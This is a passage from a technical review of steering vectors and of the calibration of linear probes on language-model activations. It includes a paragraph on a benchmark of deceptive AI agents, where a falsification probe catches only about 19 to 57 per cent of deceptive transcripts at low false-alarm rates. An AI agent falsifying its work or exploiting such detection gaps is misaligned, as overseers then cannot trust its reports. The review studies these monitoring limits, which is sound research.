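*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares emotion directions computed from two separate groups of five speakers, in a model that processes speech. The two directions for "angry" had a similarity of 0.65, but "angry" from one group was almost as similar (0.60) to "surprise" from the other. For "happy" the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. "Sad" was much more distinct, with a similarity between groups 0.58 higher than its similarity to the closest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from using the same speakers for both, which a comparison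 within one group would not have revealed.

A stable vector may still have inconsistent effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from 250 training samples moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, for every type of prompt used to create them. But the answers moved the opposite way for 29 to 43 per cent of individual inputs, and for about half in the six least steerable datasets. This is close to a TCAV score of 0.57 to 0.71, except that steering takes a finite step rather than an infinitesimal one. More training samples are unlikely to help much, since vectors from 250 samples are already fairly stable.

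Disagreement among the training pairs is a better warning sign of weak or unreliable steering. The more closely the individual activation differences pointed in the same direction, the larger and more reliable the steering effect was. This agreement also predicted how well the direction separated the positive and negative examples, so in this case directions that separated the examples well also tended to steer well.

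### False alarms

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs. Doubling every value of $w\cdot a+b$ would turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.98 but leave the AUC unchanged. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a probe is calibrated, and it doesn't guarantee that the probe is usable as an alarm.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts of a Gemini model, using the activations of a smaller model that processed the same transcripts. But with a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification, and with a limit of 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Even a 2 per cent false alarm rate may be too high for long conversations. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, and false alarms are independent, 18 per cent of honest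 ten-turn conversations would be flagged.

### Calibration on familiar data

Most studies of language-model probes measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, usually ten, by stated probability. If bin $m$ has $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, an average stated probability $\bar p_m$ and an observed frequency $f_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m\rvert$$

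Unlike the Brier score, the ECE doesn't measure how well a probe tells inputs apart, so a probe that always outputs the concept's overall frequency has an ECE of 0.

The probes in the next table predict whether a language model's answer is correct, except those of Mishra and colleagues, which predict whether a given medical answer is correct. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven question-answering datasets. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge other models' answers, and trained their probes to minimise the Brier score.

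| Study | Labelled examples | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 800 for training | 0.34 (all four styles) |
| Srey and colleagues | About 800 per dataset for training | 0.22 |
| *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* | About 11,000 for training | about 0.03 |
| Radharapu and colleagues | 10,200 and 12,700 in total | 0.02 to 0.09 (six judges) |

The well-calibrated probes were trained on the most data. A weakly penalised logistic regression can nearly always separate only 800 examples perfectly in a few thousand dimensions, and it then gives new examples probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when it is often wrong about them. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since the tasks, models and fitting methods also differ. For example, *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* reduced each input to the 100 most informative features before the final fit.

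More flexible probes are less well calibrated when training data is scarce. With 600 training examples per domain, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small neural networks had substantially higher calibration errors than linear probes in every domain.

Analysts can also correct a probe's probabilities after training, using held-out labelled examples. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from the probe's scores to the labels. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible step function that never decreases. In the medical study, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.23, probably because it overfitted the roughly 100 available examples.

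Mishra and colleagues note that nearly all their ECE values remain above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration. But they measured the corrected probes on only about 100 examples. With ten examples in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The original ECE of 0.34 is clearly bad, but the 0.135 after Platt scaling may be mostly noise.

### Do Bayesian probes help?

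MMLU, a general-knowledge test, allows a more precise comparison because it has 14,042 questions. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* reports the ECE on MMLU before and after isotonic regression. The table compares the model's own highest output probability with a Bayesian probe and a simpler probe that fits a normal distribution to each number in the activation.

| Model | Model's own probability | Bayesian probe | Simpler probe |
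|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 → 0.022 | 0.030 → 0.027 | 0.025 → 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.023 | 0.028 → 0.027 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.093 → 0.024 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.028 → 0.025 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.196 → 0.021 | 0.033 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.023 |

Both probes are well calibrated before any adjustment, and the Bayesian probe has no advantage. After isotonic regression, the model's own probability is about as well calibrated as either probe, and in Qwen3-8B it has the lowest calibration error. It is still less useful there, with an AUC of 0.65 against 0.83 for the Bayesian probe.

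This is only a weak test of Bayesian probing. The Bayesian part models how each layer's activations depend on the previous layer's, and an ordinary penalised logistic regression then produces the final probability. Unlike Gaussian process probes, the method does not average over many possible probes. A Bayesian method would also be more likely to show an advantage with 50 examples than with 11,000.

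### Calibration on shifted data

Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on one collection of judgements, PPE, and tested them on two others. The next table shows ECE for the probe, then for the confidence the judge stated in words.

| Test data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness (familiar) | 0.075 / 0.174 | 0.025 / 0.131 | 0.028 / 0.108 |
| JudgeBench (shifted) | 0.119 / 0.188 | 0.077 / 0.145 | 0.059 / 0.107 |
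| RewardBench (shifted) | 0.145 / 0.038 | 0.067 / 0.045 | 0.106 / 0.027 |

The probes outperformed stated confidence on JudgeBench but did worse on RewardBench, where the judges are more often right. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and consider this useful when mistakes have serious consequences.

Another possible explanation for the probes' calibration and underconfidence is that some of them barely distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 8B had an AUC of 0.52, which is close to chance. Such a probe can be fairly well calibrated if it always gives a probability near the judge's usual accuracy, but it then becomes underconfident on an easier test, where the judge is right more often. The probe for Qwen 32B was more informative, with an AUC of 0.71.

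A shift in the data can also make calibration much worse. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right in 13.8 per cent of cases with the old threshold and 86.8 per cent with one chosen for the new data. These figures add up to about 100, which suggests that the probe gave nearly every video one answer at the old threshold and the opposite answer at the new one. If so, the second figure mostly reflects how common that opposite answer is in the benchmark.

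Temperature scaling, the most popular correction for neural networks, can't repair this. It divides every score by a constant $T$ before computing the probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)/T}}$$

Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that the method never changes which class a classifier ranks first. If a probe outputs 0.95 for videos of which only 14 per cent are "ready", no $T$ can lower that output below 0.5. Platt scaling with an adjustable intercept could reach 0.14, but it needs labels from the new data. According to *Have I Seen Enough?*, such a repair helps only when the share of positive cases has changed, and otherwise slightly lowers accuracy. Someone who deploys a probe may not know whether that share has changed.

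Temperature scaling has similar limits for the probabilities that language models themselves produce. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found in a test on shifted data that temperature scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence.

Averaging several probes might help on text unlike their training data if the probes make different errors. Srey and colleagues tested two such ensembles on factual claims from longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. One averaged three probes trained on different types of question, and the other averaged three that used different features of the model's activity. Simple probes trained on short questions, including these ensembles, were competitive overall with methods that need no training, but neither group was consistently better. Some probes performed close to chance on some subjects. These results concern how well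 the methods separate true claims from false ones, so they don't show whether averaging makes a probe's probabilities more accurate on new text.
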